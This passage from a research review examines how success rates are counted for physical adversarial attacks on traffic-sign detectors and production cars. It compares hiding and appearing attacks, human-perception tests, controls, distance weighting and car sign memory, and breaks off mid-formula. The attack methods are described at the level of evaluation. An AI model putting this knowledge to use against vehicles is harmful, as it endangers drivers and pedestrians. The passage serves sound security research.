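The overall rate was 83.3%, but rates differed greatly between the signs, possibly because the images had different starting points. Image models contain little information about Chinese speed limit signs, and without help DiffSign reached only 15% for them in digital tests. Ma and colleagues therefore let the program start from a picture of a real 5 km/h sign and replace part of it, for example putting a robot where the number was. Such an image may keep more of the original sign than one generated from noise, which would help it trigger the detector but might also make people more likely to recognise the sign.

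DiffSign transferred better than the other methods in the same digital test, averaging 82.7% across eight detectors. Ma and colleagues also report high success on two commercial systems.

### Whether people see a sign too

An accurate copy of a stop sign would meet the formal condition for an appearing attack in nearly every frame. But it would also mislead drivers, as a blanket over a real sign would, and so reveal no weakness in the detector. A test therefore also has to check that people do not see a sign.

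Ma and colleagues tested this with 121 participants. Their main question, taken from Sato and colleagues, was "Do you think there is a real [Sign Type] in this image?" They also asked whether the image was likely to appear in daily life. The table shows the answers beside the average detection rates from the digital test. Ma and colleagues split the images made with Sato and colleagues' method into those with and without the word "STOP".

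| Image | Taken for a real sign | Likely in daily life | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 90% | not reported | not reported |
| Sato and colleagues, with "STOP" | 68% | 63% | 45.8% |
| Sato and colleagues, without "STOP" | 26% | 18% | 15.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 21% | 12% | 17.0% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% | 82.7% |

Including the word "STOP" tripled the detection rate, but it also makes a large difference to how people see the images. If a study measured success by detection rate alone, the images that fail the human criterion would score higher.

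DiffSign did no better than Zhao and colleagues' older pattern on the main question. Participants did find its images more like something they might see in a street, although most still thought them unlikely.

Sampling error makes small differences between these percentages hard to interpret. If each of the 121 participants gave one answer per method, the margin of error around 21% would be about 7 percentage points. That is much smaller than the gap between 21% and 68%, but larger than the gap between 21% and 26%.

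It is also unclear how many of the 21% really saw a stop sign. Even for an ordinary sign, 10% of participants answered no, so some answers were careless or reflected doubts about the picture. The published results give no comparable figure for a picture with nothing sign-like in it. A hint comes from a separate experiment in which Ma and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the description, generated three images for each version, and showed them to 100 people.

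| Removed from the description | People who saw a stop sign | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All four | 16% | 54% |

With all four features removed, 16% of people still recognised a stop sign. If about that many would say yes to almost any image, DiffSign's 21% is close to the minimum. Each row has only three images, so this is a rough guide, but the row for text fits the user study, since people rely on the word far more than the detector does.

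The wording of the main question also matters, because people may answer "no" whether they saw only graffiti or a poor imitation of a sign. Someone who notices a strange poster that resembles a stop sign could truthfully say it is not a real one, but might still slow down when driving. Only those who saw nothing but graffiti fully meet the condition for an attack.

The question told participants what to look for before they saw the pictures. A driver has a few seconds, first sees the object from far away, and isn't expecting a test. Results for drivers could therefore differ in either direction, because a driver might miss the object or might react to a red shape before noticing the ghost on it. Sato and colleagues' much more favourable figure of 93% came from the same basic question, so the choice of images alone can change the result a great deal.

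Separate percentages for people and detectors also don't show how often a detector reports a sign in an image that people don't take for one. Suppose a detector reports a sign on 83 of 100 images and people take 21 for real signs. If all 21 are among the 83, only 62 images are successful attacks. If 17 of the 21 are the images that the detector missed, the number is 79. The lower number is more plausible if images that people take for real signs also tend to trigger the detector. A researcher could settle this by counting the images in which the detector reports a sign and most people do not.

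### How often a harmless object has the same effect

Detectors sometimes report signs on ordinary objects, and those detections should not count toward an appearing attack's success. The clean control is a similar object without the attack pattern, filmed from the same positions and run through the same detector at the same threshold. If the detector reports a stop sign in 60% of frames with an attack poster and 10% of frames with an ordinary poster, the pattern accounts for about 50 percentage points. For a hiding attack, the control is the unaltered sign, and the baseline is how often the detector misses it.

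The meaning of "similar" depends on the claim. Testing on a bare wall shows only that the detector reports no sign when there is nothing to detect. Testing on a plain red board of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from colour and shape.

Sitawarin and colleagues came closest to a full control because their attack starts with a harmless object, such as a logo. When they applied 100 random changes of view to the unaltered logos, the classifier's label kept changing and its average confidence was low. In one example from *Rogue Signs*, the classifier labelled the original logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59 and the altered logo "stop" with a confidence of 1.0.

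The blank discs were less reassuring, because the classifier often labelled them with high confidence, although the label was arbitrary and changed with the angle and brightness. A plain round board could therefore make this system report a sign without any attack. The control rate would be low if success means "stop" and possibly high if it means any sign, so experimenters have to choose the target class before they count successes.

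The closest thing to a control for DiffSign is a version without the detection loss. It uses the same image model and the same kind of description, but nothing steers the picture towards being detected. In the digital test, success fell to 0.9% for stop signs and 0.3% for speed limits. Almost all of DiffSign's effect on YOLO v5 therefore comes from the detection loss.

That conclusion may not carry over to other detectors. Ma and colleagues used the same description to generate images with Sato and colleagues' method, which also involves no search. Without the word "STOP", these images produced a detection in 8% of cases on YOLO v5 but 44% on Mask R-CNN. DiffSign's success rate on Mask R-CNN was 100%. Against that 44%, the search added 56 percentage points, which is still a large effect but much smaller than the 92 points implied by using the YOLO v5 result as the control.

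The evidence is thinner for printed objects. Ma and colleagues report no outdoor test of an ordinary poster. Zhao and colleagues report only one control, the unaltered stop sign, which does not measure false detections. Eykholt and colleagues report no count for a harmless sticker either, and their experiment needs one most because its threshold is low.

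## How results on single frames become a success rate

To turn detections on single frames into a success rate, researchers must decide which frames to include and what counts as a success. These choices can change the result by tens of percentage points, even with the same attack object and detector.

### One recording, several percentages

Suppose a car drives past an unaltered stop sign while its camera records 100 frames, and the detector finds the sign in 90 of them. The driver then repeats the drive with an altered sign. This time the detector reports a stop sign in 30 frames, something else in 20 and nothing in 50.

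The hiding rate is 70% if success means that the detector reports no stop sign, but 50% if a wrong label does not count as hiding the sign.

A researcher might also leave out the 10 frames in which the detector missed the unaltered sign, perhaps because the car was still far away, since those misses can't be attributed to the attack. Suppose these frames are among the 50 with no detection. The hiding rate is then 60 out of 90 (66.7%) if wrong labels count, and 40 out of 90 (44.4%) if they don't.

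Those two figures depend on how many of the 10 frames the detector finds the altered sign in. If it found the sign in all 10, the rates would be 77.8% and 55.6%. This can happen because two drives never produce exactly the same frames. In a digital test, a researcher can paste the pattern into the same picture and compare the two versions, but on a road the best match is a frame from about the same distance.

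Now suppose a fake object stands at the roadside instead of a sign, and the detector gives the same outputs. The 30 stop-sign detections are now the successes, so the appearing rate is 30%. The 20 frames with other labels, which counted as successes under the looser hiding rule, are now failures.

The same detector outputs therefore give a hiding rate of 70% or an appearing rate of 30%. The hiding attack reduced the number of stop-sign detections from 90 to 30, while the appearing attack raised it to 30 from whatever a harmless object would have produced, possibly zero. The difference in rates therefore doesn't mean that the hiding attack is more than twice as good.

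Both rates depend on the confidence threshold. If 8 of the 30 stop-sign detections score between 0.25 and 0.5, raising the threshold to 0.5 removes them, so the generous hiding rate rises to 78% and the appearing rate falls to 22%. The detector would probably miss the unaltered sign more often too, so the researcher would have to rerun the control at the new threshold.

### The stop sign that became a bird

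The rule for wrong labels matters more for some attacks than for others. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Object Detectors* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) describes three videos of altered stop signs, filmed from a slowly moving car. The car started about 200 feet (61 metres) away, and only detections with a confidence above 30% counted. An ordinary stop sign stood beside each altered one as a control, and Faster R-CNN detected it in every frame, so no frames had to be excluded.

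They designed one pattern to cause any error at all. Faster R-CNN labelled that sign "bird" in 6 of 367 frames and detected nothing there in the other 361. They designed the other two patterns to produce particular labels. The table gives the counts and the resulting hiding rates.

| Intended label | Stop sign | Wrong label | Nothing | Hiding rate, wrong labels count | Hiding rate, wrong labels don't count |
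|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0 | 6 | 361 | 100% | 98.4% |
| "Person" | 1 | 190 | 214 | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| "Sports ball" | 0 | 161 | 284 | 100% | 63.8% |

The choice of rule hardly changes the hiding rate for the "bird" video but nearly halves it for the "person" video. The sign in the "person" video also has a third success rate, 46.9%, for the goal its designers intended.

Chen and colleagues note that the "person" detections had only medium confidence. A higher threshold would turn some of them into missing detections, which would raise the strict hiding rate and lower the rate for "person". The generous hiding rate would stay almost the same, because only one frame contains a stop-sign detection.

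### Four goals with different denominators

Jia and colleagues wrote down a separate rule for each of four goals. In every case the success rate is

$$R_s=\frac{\sum N_s}{\sum N_a}\times 100\%$$

where $N_s$ is 1 for a successful frame and 0 otherwise, and $N_a$ is 1 for a frame that belongs in the denominator. The last column of the table comes from a test in which they filmed the objects from a vehicle at 20 to 30 km/h, over the last 30 metres on a sunny day, and ran YOLO v5 on the video.

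| Goal | Successful frame | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Unaltered 40 km/h sign scores above 0.25, altered sign below 0.25 | All frames | 96.5% of 824 |
| Appearing | Object detected as a 5 km/h sign | All frames | 60.5% of 630 |
| Non-target | Unaltered sign read as 40, altered sign not read as 40 | Frames with the unaltered sign read correctly | 90.5% of 525 |
| Target | Unaltered sign read as 40, altered sign read as 60 | Frames with the unaltered sign read correctly | 92.9% of 645 |

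Under the hiding rule, a frame in which the detector misses the unaltered sign can never be a success, but it stays in the denominator. In the invented example, only 40 of the 100 frames would count as successes, so the hiding rate would be 40%, lower than any of the rates calculated above from the same recording.

This strictness makes some published results puzzling. When Jia and colleagues tried their patterns on another detector, CenterNet, they reported a hiding rate of 97.6% and an appearing rate of 19.7% over distances up to 30 metres. They say the attacks transfer weakly to CenterNet partly because it is inaccurate on small, distant signs. But under their own rule, a hiding rate of 97.6% requires CenterNet to detect the unaltered sign in at least 97.6% of frames, including the distant ones. CenterNet may have done so, or the researchers may not have checked the unaltered sign frame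 by frame. If they didn't, poor detection at long distances would by itself raise the hiding rate and lower the appearing rate.

The non-target rule is based on whether the most likely class is still "40", so it does not specify how to count frames in which the detector reports no sign. In the invented example, the non-target rate is 22.2% (20 out of 90) if only wrong labels count, and 66.7% if missing detections count too. Counting only wrong labels fits the design better, because the search for this pattern is meant to keep the box confidence high.

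The target attack could do better than the non-target attack, despite its stricter goal, because the two used different printed patterns. Any sign read as 60 is also not read as 40, so the target pattern would have scored at least 92.9% under the non-target rule.

### What recent papers count

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use different rules for turning results on single frames into a success rate. *The Outline of Deception* uses edge patches that form a narrow ring around the rim of a sign. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues project an infrared pattern, visible to some cameras but not to people, onto a sign. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues place a rotating infrared display in front of the sign.

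| Paper | Any wrong class | Chosen class | Missing detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Outline of Deception* | Counted | Not tested | Cannot occur |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Counted separately | Counted separately | Counted separately |
| Kühr and colleagues | Counted | Not tested | Unclear for detectors |

The four models in *The Outline of Deception* are classifiers, so its success rates are misclassification rates. The test set contains 265 images, five for each of 53 kinds of sign, and includes only images that all four models classified correctly before the attack. This keeps the models' existing errors out of the success rates, but it also leaves out the images that were already difficult.

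The highest digital success rates, between 80% and 92% depending on the model, are each the best result from 100 rounds of training. For ResNet18, the rate ranged from 40% to 89% over those rounds. The transfer test used only altered images that had already fooled the model used to design them, and up to 74% of these also fooled another model. If an attack fools its own model on 80% of images and 74% of those transfer, only about 59% of all images fool both models.

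The physical test was even narrower, using only the samples that transferred best, printed on A4 paper and photographed from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The prints fooled the original model in 78.3% of cases and the other three in 43.3% to 51.7%. All four models had recognised the matching unaltered prints, so poor print quality alone does not explain the errors.

Zimmer and colleagues report the three outcomes separately, and their results show how much the goal matters. In a digital test with simulated dim light, their attack made a classifier of German signs misclassify them in 95.1% of cases. When the goal was to have a stop sign classified as a particular speed limit, the rate was 76.4%. In simulated bright light, the two rates fell to 28.6% and 1.3%. The tests used different sets of signs, so the goal may not account for the whole gap.

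They define hiding in two ways. The formula for success requires only that the detector no longer report the sign's true class, so a stop sign labelled "speed limit 50" would count as hidden. However, the search for a pattern continues until every class scores below the threshold, and the stated goal is a sign that the system no longer detects. The two definitions should agree when the search succeeds on a digital image, but they can differ when a camera films the projected pattern from a new position.

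The physical results also use two different denominators. With a stationary camera, Zimmer and colleagues tried ten patterns for each goal and reported how many worked. With a moving car, they reported the share of video frames in which the attack worked. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure the effect of movement. Hiding went from 100% with the stationary camera outdoors to 79.8% at 10 km/h, while the attack that turned a speed limit into a higher one went from 80% to 93.7%.

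Kühr and colleagues count every misclassified frame in a 30-second video. They tested ten classifiers and two detectors. For the detectors, the term "misclassified" does not by itself make clear whether a frame with no detection counts. As a control, they left the display in place and rotating but switched off its lights. With the 30-centimetre display, the two main classifiers then recognised every image correctly, so the device itself was not causing the errors.

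A rule that counts any wrong class as a success suits this attack. One classifier's most common wrong label for the stop sign was "road work" in the simulation, but usually "no vehicles" with the real display. The success rate was nearly 100% at every distance, but it could have been close to zero if success had required "road work".

### Distance, angle and averages

A vehicle's distance from a sign changes as it approaches, so a single success rate has to combine results from many distances. Wang and colleagues explain that earlier studies usually calculate a rate for each of several distance ranges and then average the rates. Many of these studies call an attack effective if the rate is high in most of the ranges.

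Wang and colleagues rebuilt the hiding attack of Eykholt's team and tested it outdoors on the model it was designed for. Its average success rate was 56.8%, but this ranged from 10.0% at 5 to 10 metres to 100% at 25 to 30 metres. The result would have been almost 100% if the test had covered only 20 to 30 metres, and about 17% if it had covered only 5 to 15 metres. The rebuilt attack of Jia's team had a similar average, 47.5%, but was weakest at 15 to 20 metres, where it succeeded in 3.1% of frames.

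An average over ranges can also differ from an average over frames. A car at constant speed records about the same number of frames in each 5-metre range. If it slows to half speed for the last 10 metres, it records twice as many frames there. The attack by Eykholt's team would then succeed in 49% of frames, compared with the 57% obtained by weighting each range equally.

Angles raise the same problem. Jia and colleagues divided their main outdoor tests into five distance ranges and five angle ranges. They recorded more than 200 frames for each combination, moving the camera towards the sign at a constant speed within each range. One angle range runs from 30 degrees on the left to 30 degrees on the right. A car on a straight road spends most of its approach in that range, but an equal average over all 25 combinations would give it a weight of only 20%.

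The height of the sign can matter as much as its distance. When Jia and colleagues raised their appearing object from 1.5 to 5.5 metres, its success rate increased from 60% to 100% within 10 metres but dropped by 25% between 15 and 20 metres. The hiding attack's success rate hardly changed within 25 metres. The result of comparing the two attacks would therefore have depended on the height tested.

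Whether an average summarizes the results fairly depends on what the car does with a detection. Wang and colleagues therefore propose separate estimates for complete systems, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks.

### Neighbouring frames are not separate trials

Some studies score runs of consecutive frames instead of averaging over single frames. For example, a hiding attack might count as successful only if the detector misses the sign ten times in a row. The score then depends on the order of the misses as well as their number. Suppose a detector misses a sign in 50 of 100 frames, a frame-level success rate of 50%. If misses and detections alternate, no run of ten misses occurs. If all the misses come in the first half of the video, 41 of the 91 possible ten-frame runs consist entirely of misses.

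Real videos are usually closer to the second pattern, because neighbouring frames are similar. In the "bird" video, the car moved about 17 centimetres between frames, if the 367 frames cover the whole 61 metres. At 20 metres from the sign, this changes its apparent size by less than 1%. The print, the background and the light also stay almost the same, so a detector that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

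This makes a large number of frames less informative than it seems. A hiding rate of 70% from 100 independent trials has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If the frames instead come in ten groups of ten, and every frame in a group has the same result, there are only ten independent trials and the margin of error is about 28 percentage points.

The videos of Kühr and colleagues are an extreme case, because the camera stayed at one distance for 30 seconds. They chose this length to capture irregularities in the rotating display, and it does, but filming for longer at 10 metres does not show what happens at 5. In one test with a 30 km/h sign, the success rate was 3% at 5 metres, 77% at 10, 100% at 15 and 56% at 20. For judging how the attack would work on an approaching car, the four distances are more informative than the hundreds of frames at each one.

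Counting patterns, as Zimmer and colleagues did with the stationary camera, makes the trials closer to independent, although all ten patterns shared the same sign and position. But ten is a small sample. If each pattern had an 80% chance of working, all ten would still work in about one test out of nine, so a result of 100% does not rule out a much lower true rate.

The whole drive is the natural unit for estimating how often an attack would work on a new approach. Researchers would need to repeat the drive, preferably on different days and with newly printed objects, and report how many times the attack succeeded. They would also need to define success separately for hiding and appearing attacks.

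## Tests on production cars

On a production car, researchers usually cannot count the frames in which an attack succeeds, because the software does not expose the detector's boxes and scores. They see only what the car reports, normally as a small sign symbol on the dashboard. Each drive toward the sign therefore gives one result, success or failure, and the tester has to decide when to read the display.

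### When to read the dashboard

The right moment to check the dashboard depends on the sign. In the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, a new speed limit appeared only as the car passed the sign. A tester who checked 10 metres earlier would see no new limit and might credit the attack, although the same would happen with an unaltered sign. One of the cars showed the stop symbol while approaching a stop sign and removed it on passing, so a tester who checked afterwards would never see it. Either mistake would give a hiding rate of 100% even for a sticker that has no effect, and only a run with an unaltered sign would reveal the error.

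Wang and colleagues therefore judge the display at the moment when the driver has to react. A hiding attack succeeds unless the car correctly displays the sign at that moment. A stop sign has to appear on the display before the car passes it, and a speed limit as the car passes it.

Under this rule, an attack succeeds if the car displays the wrong sign, such as 45 mph for a 25 mph sign, because the car has not displayed the real sign correctly. An attack that delays the display fails if the sign still appears before the car passes it. For example, if stickers make a car show a stop sign from 5 metres away instead of the usual 40, the attack counts as a failure, even though a car travelling at 50 km/h could not stop in the remaining distance.

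### Four cars and 30 combinations

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, which they call C1 to C4. They listed five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) and said that the test cars were four of these, without revealing which four. Only C1 and C2 recognise stop signs, and only C2, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, so there are five functions to attack.

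The researchers tested the hiding attacks of Eykholt's, Zhao's and Jia's teams against each of the five functions. They chose these three attacks because all had already transferred, as physical objects, to models other than the ones they were designed on. They made each attack twice, once with YOLO v5 and once with Faster R-CNN as the substitute model, which gave 30 combinations of function, attack and substitute.

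The tests took place on the empty roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, with a light meter to keep conditions similar. The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit. Each run started about 50 metres away, too far away for the car to detect an unaltered sign, and the driver kept to the site's limit of 5 mph (8 km/h). Every combination got three runs. The unaltered signs also got three runs per function, and the cars displayed them correctly in all 15.

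Two combinations succeeded, both against C2's stop-sign function. The attack by Eykholt's team, designed on Faster R-CNN, and the attack by Zhao's team, designed on YOLO v5, each hid the sign in all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed in every run. The table compares these results with two measures of how well the attacks transfer to academic detectors.

| Attack | Transfer rate from the original paper | Rebuilt attack, average on six academic detectors | Successful combinations on cars |
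|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 42.6% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 38.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 35.7% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 39.1% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Wang and colleagues describe 6.67% as almost an order of magnitude below the 51.6% from the original papers. The cars were clearly harder to fool than the published rates suggest, but the two numbers measure different things. The 51.6% is an average of frame-level rates that range from 18.9%, the share of outdoor frames in which Faster R-CNN missed Eykholt's stickered sign, to 89.8%, which matches the average of Jia's hiding rates on four academic detectors. The 6.67% is a share of combinations, each scored on whole approaches, and an attack that hides a sign in half of all frames can still fail on every approach.

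The published transfer rates also predicted poorly which attack would work. The attack with the lowest rate succeeded once, while the one with the highest never did. Neither substitute model was better for C2. Eykholt's attack failed when designed on YOLO v5, and Zhao's failed when designed on Faster R-CNN.

It is unclear why C2's stop-sign function was vulnerable when its speed-limit function resisted all six attacks. Wang and colleagues speculate that a carmaker may tune recognition differently for some signs, accept more missed signs to avoid false alarms, or use an older model because cars take years to develop. The false-alarm explanation would matter for comparing the two goals, because a carmaker can reduce false alarms by raising the confidence threshold, which makes hiding easier and appearing harder.

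### What limits the result

A result of 0 out of 3 does not prove that an attack never works, because one that works on 40% of approaches would fail three times in a row about 22% of the time (0.6³). However, such an attack would succeed once or twice in three runs 72% of the time, and none of the 30 combinations gave such a mixed result. Most of them must therefore have worked almost always or almost never under the test conditions.

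Those conditions were narrow, because the runs for one combination used the same print on the same roof in similar light. Wang and colleagues stopped at three runs because three with each of their 14 signs already took more than two hours per car. They estimated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely.

The low speed probably made hiding signs harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. At 20 frames a second, a camera would record about 450 frames at the lower speed and 75 at the higher one, so the detector had about six times as many chances to find the sign. These attacks might therefore work more often in normal traffic. This is less certain because motion blur could obscure the attack pattern as well as the sign.

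Wang and colleagues also had to reconstruct the attacks, because none of the three teams had released its code. They worked from the papers and consulted the teams. In tests with the original models and distances, the rebuilt versions of Eykholt's and Jia's attacks came close to the published rates (60.5% rebuilt against 63.5% published, and 98.7% against 98.8%). The rebuilt version of Zhao's attack did considerably better than the published one, at 84.5% against 60.5%.

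The rebuilt version of Jia's attack failed on all four cars, but this is weak evidence about what the original would have done. Jia's team developed the original for a 40 km/h sign. On stop signs, the rebuilt version hid the sign in only 47.5% of outdoor frames, even on the model it was designed for, and its transfer rate to other detectors was far below the published one. The detectors also differed, so the gap does not prove that the reconstruction was faulty.

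Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers of the results and agreed with them to keep the cars anonymous. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the test on C2 or check whether a software update has since removed the weakness.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They calculated this by adding up the sales of all five listed brands, including one they did not test. The estimate also assumes that one model represents its whole brand. Without the untested brand, the share would be between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it is.

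The signs stood on a car park roof only for the test, so no map could have included them. The attacks therefore cannot have failed because the cars took speed limits from a map, which no sticker would affect.

### Misread speed limits on two other cars

Researchers in two earlier tests also altered real signs, but scored the results differently. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Nir Morgulis and three colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman International tried to make a car misread one speed limit as another. They generated about 1,500 altered signs using their own classifiers, showed them on a television, and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles. Then they ran a different classifier on the photographs. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it could read the original sign. The researchers chose some of these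 by hand and printed them at full size.

The researchers placed altered and ordinary signs around a test track in the Negev desert and drove one unnamed car past them for several laps, at 30 to 70 km/h and in changing light. They recorded the recognition system's output from the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's electronic units, so they did not have to watch the dashboard. The recordings contained only the system's final output, not the detector's bounding boxes.

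The car reported the correct limit, reported the limit the attacker had chosen, did not react, or stopped recognising signs for about a minute because the system had frozen. The researchers counted the chosen limit and the freeze as successes. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. The text does not give the exact number of signs or laps.

This is good evidence that some altered signs can fool a production system repeatedly at normal road speeds. It is weak evidence about typical altered signs, because the researchers printed only the most promising candidates. Before the selection step, they had expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer.

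Jia and colleagues used a new 2021 car, also unnamed, that recognised only speed limit signs and displayed the limit after passing them. They altered two 40 km/h signs, one to hide the sign and the other to make the system recognise it as any other sign. Each attack counted as a success if the car did not display "40" after passing the sign. Both attacks succeeded, and the car displayed the correct limit for an unaltered sign.

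Wang and colleagues checked with Jia's team and report that it tried each attack on the car only once. An attack that works on one approach in five would have a 20% chance of succeeding in a single trial, so one success shows that the attack can work but not how often. The rates above 90% from Jia's driving tests are for YOLO v5, not for this car.

The table applies the success rules to the same four reactions. Some entries for the hiding tests are hypothetical, because only Harman's researchers reported a frozen system.

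| What the car reports | Wang and colleagues (hiding) | Jia and colleagues (hiding or misreading) | *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (misreading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Wrong sign chosen by the attacker | Success | Success | Success |
| No sign | Success | Success | Failure |
| Nothing, because the system has frozen | Success | Success | Success |

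If a car ignores an altered sign, the attack is therefore a complete success in a hiding test but a failure in the Harman test. Harman's researchers sensibly regard ignoring a manipulated sign as a valid way to deal with an attack, so their 40% is not a hiding rate. Under Wang's rule, the same laps would have given a rate of 40% or higher, depending on how often the car did not react.

### False signs on production cars

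An appearing attack succeeds if the car displays a sign where none stands. The tester again has to choose the right moment to check the display, since a false speed limit may appear only after the car has passed the object.

In 2024, Sato and colleagues tried their generated images on one Tesla model, aiming to make it detect a stop sign that wasn't there. Wang and colleagues report that this team, too, made only one attempt per attack. Single attempts with many images can show how many images work, but not how reliable each one is, which matters to a driver who passes the same poster every day. If six of ten images succeed on their only attempt, those six may work every time, or all ten may work on 60% of approaches.

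Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign on two commercial systems from two leading car brands, using two types of sign in different positions, and report an overall success rate of 97%. If every trial carried equal weight, that rate would require at least 29 trials, so it did not come from just a few lucky attempts. Their posters fooled YOLO v5 outdoors in a lower share of frames (83.3%), but the two figures are compatible because a car may display a sign that its detector found in only some of the frames.

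Unlike a printed poster, a projected sign can appear and disappear before most people notice it. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues call this a "split-second phantom attack" in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), where ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems. Such a short display could plausibly be enough, since Wang and colleagues found that three of their four cars kept a real sign in memory after it was in view for one second.

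Projections and DiffSign posters also test different weaknesses in the software. If the projected image is an ordinary stop sign, the detector works correctly when it recognises it, and the weakness is that the system accepts a brief image without checking for a solid sign. A high success rate for projections would therefore not show that disguised posters work equally well.

### Comparing hiding with appearing

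At face value, the car tests suggest that appearing attacks are far easier than hiding attacks. The success rate was 97% for DiffSign, an appearing attack, and 6.67% for the three hiding attacks. Jia and colleagues had expected the opposite. They argued that appearing attacks are harder and should transfer less well because they have to imitate the features of a sign, while hiding attacks only have to remove them. Their tests on academic detectors supported this view. On Faster R-CNN, their hiding attack worked in 95.0% of frames and their appearing attack in 54.7%. On RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, the rates were 71.0% and 11.9%.

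The car results do not refute that argument, because the attacks differed in method as well as goal. DiffSign is several years newer than the hiding attacks and transferred much better than older appearing attacks in digital tests. A hiding attack designed with similar care might also do better on cars. The studies also had different purposes. Ma and colleagues were introducing an attack, while Wang and colleagues were checking whether other teams' attacks worked across several cars, and tried each attack on every car that recognised the sign.

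Pooling all the tests would not solve the problem, because a combined hiding rate would mix Jia's two single attempts, one of them aimed at misreading, with Wang's 90 runs, and a combined appearing rate would mix posters with projections. The cars also differ, and a car that is vulnerable to one kind of attack may resist the other. If C2 does use a high threshold for stop signs, for example, it should be unusually vulnerable to hiding and unusually resistant to false stop signs.

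The tests show that both hiding and appearing attacks can work on production systems. A hiding attack worked repeatedly on one car's stop-sign function, and another worked once on a different car's speed limit function. False signs worked on systems from two brands. The tests don't give a success rate for cars in general or show which goal is harder on any particular car.

A direct comparison would test both attacks on the same function of the same car. Researchers would design both objects on the same substitute model and drive the same approaches at the same speed. The control would be an unaltered sign for hiding and an ordinary poster for appearing. C2's stop-sign function would be a good place to start because two hiding attacks already work on it, but outsiders do not know which car C2 is.

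## How a car's memory of signs changes both success rates

If a car remembers the signs it detects, detecting a sign in only a few frames during an approach may be enough to make a hiding attack fail or an appearing attack succeed for that whole approach.

### A sign shown for one second

Wang and colleagues looked for such a memory in the four cars on which they had tested hiding attacks. They parked each car, displayed an unaltered sign at the roadside for 1 or 3 seconds, removed it, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had stood.

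The researchers counted a speed limit as remembered if it appeared on the car's display as the car passed the empty spot. They counted a stop sign as remembered if its symbol stayed on until the car passed the spot and then disappeared. They ran each combination of display time and waiting time three times.

Three of the four cars (C2, C3 and C4) retained the sign in every run, even after a one-second display and a one-minute wait. C2 did so for both types of sign. C1, which recognises only stop signs, did not retain the sign in any run.

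In the speed limit tests, the car changed the displayed limit at the right place even though its camera had faced an empty roadside for up to a minute. The car must therefore have stored the sign's position as well as its type, and a minute of frames without a sign did not delete the record. Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorization.

In the experiment, a one-second display was always long enough, so these cars need to see a sign for at most one second, and possibly for only a few frames. The cars stood still and the sign was unaltered, so it is unknown how they treat the intermittent detections that a partly successful attack would produce. The shortest wait was 20 seconds, so C1 may still have a memory that lasts a few seconds.

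Spatial memorization can also distort test results, since a false sign remembered from one run might count as a success in the next. Ma and colleagues tested false signs on two cars, with ten runs per scenario. To prevent this problem, they moved the car away from the site after each run and made sure its memory was clear.

### How tracking differs

Researchers already knew that driving software has a shorter kind of memory called object tracking, which links detections of the same object across frames. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. (This is not the Jia team whose sign attack Wang and colleagues rebuilt.) For each object, the tracker keeps a record of position and velocity, called a track. It predicts where the object will be in the next frame and matches that prediction to the detector's boxes, usually by how much they overlap.

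The tracker creates a track only after it has detected an object in $H$ consecutive frames, which filters out brief false detections. It deletes the track after $R$ frames without a match, so a few missed frames don't end the track. Jia and colleagues used settings from earlier work, with $H$ equivalent to 0.2 seconds and $R$ to 2 seconds, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

An attack must therefore fool the detector in 60 frames in a row to erase an object that already has a track. Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack needs a success rate of more than 98%, because an attack that fails once in every 60 frames succeeds in 59/60, or 98.3%, of them. That rate is necessary only if the failures are evenly spaced, since two seconds of successful frames in a row delete the track whatever the average success rate.

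One experiment used 20 video clips of vehicles. Erasing the target from three consecutive frames disrupted tracking in at most about 25% of cases. A different attack erased the target and also made the detector report a box slightly to one side, so that the track drifted away from the real vehicle. This succeeded nearly every time. The tests were digital and did not involve signs, but they show that a few missed frames may have little effect once the software is tracking an object.

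At 54 km/h, a car covers 30 metres in two seconds. A track created 30 metres from a sign could therefore last until the car reaches the sign, much as spatial memorization would. At 8 km/h, the speed of Wang's tests, the car covers only 4.5 metres in two seconds. The two designs differ most when a car is slow or stationary, for example in a queue where a lorry blocks the view of the sign for a minute.

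### Two formulas for a whole approach

Wang and colleagues devised two estimates of attack success that account for spatial memorization, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Both use frame-level rates from ordinary detectors, so researchers can calculate them without access to a car.

Let $d$ be the distance at which the detector starts to find an unaltered sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the shortest time the system needs to memorize a sign. In that time the car travels $vt$ metres, which is the length of one memory window. The approach then contains

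$$m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

windows. For example, if the detector finds a sign from 30 metres, the car travels at 10 metres per second and the system needs half a second, each window is 5 metres long and there are six of them.

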